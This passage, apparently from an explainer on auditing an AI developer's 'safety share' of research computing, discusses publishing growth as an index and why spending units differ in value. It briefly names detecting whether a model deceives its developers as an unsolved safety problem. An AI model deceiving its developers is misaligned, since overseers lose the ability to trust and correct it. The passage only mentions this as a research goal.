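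Most of the information needed to calculate a safety share is less sensitive than that, because only the auditor needs to see the job logs. To show whether the amount of safety work is growing, Larkfield could publish each amount as an index, with 2027 set to 100. On the original definition, the 2028 index would be 150 for safety-only work and 200 for total research computing. Competitors would learn how fast Larkfield was growing, but not its size or its methods. Descriptions of individual projects are harder to publish safely, especially for mixed-purpose work, which by definition could help a competitor build a better model.

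Two units of spending on safety research can differ in value, and neither better definitions nor more careful auditing would change that. Carbon accountants can add methane to carbon dioxide because scientists have estimated how much each gas warms the planet. Nobody has a similar conversion rate between filtering dangerous requests and finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers. Larkfield could spend another 20 units repeating a test its models have always passed, and its strict share would rise by as much as if it had spent them on a problem nobody has solved.
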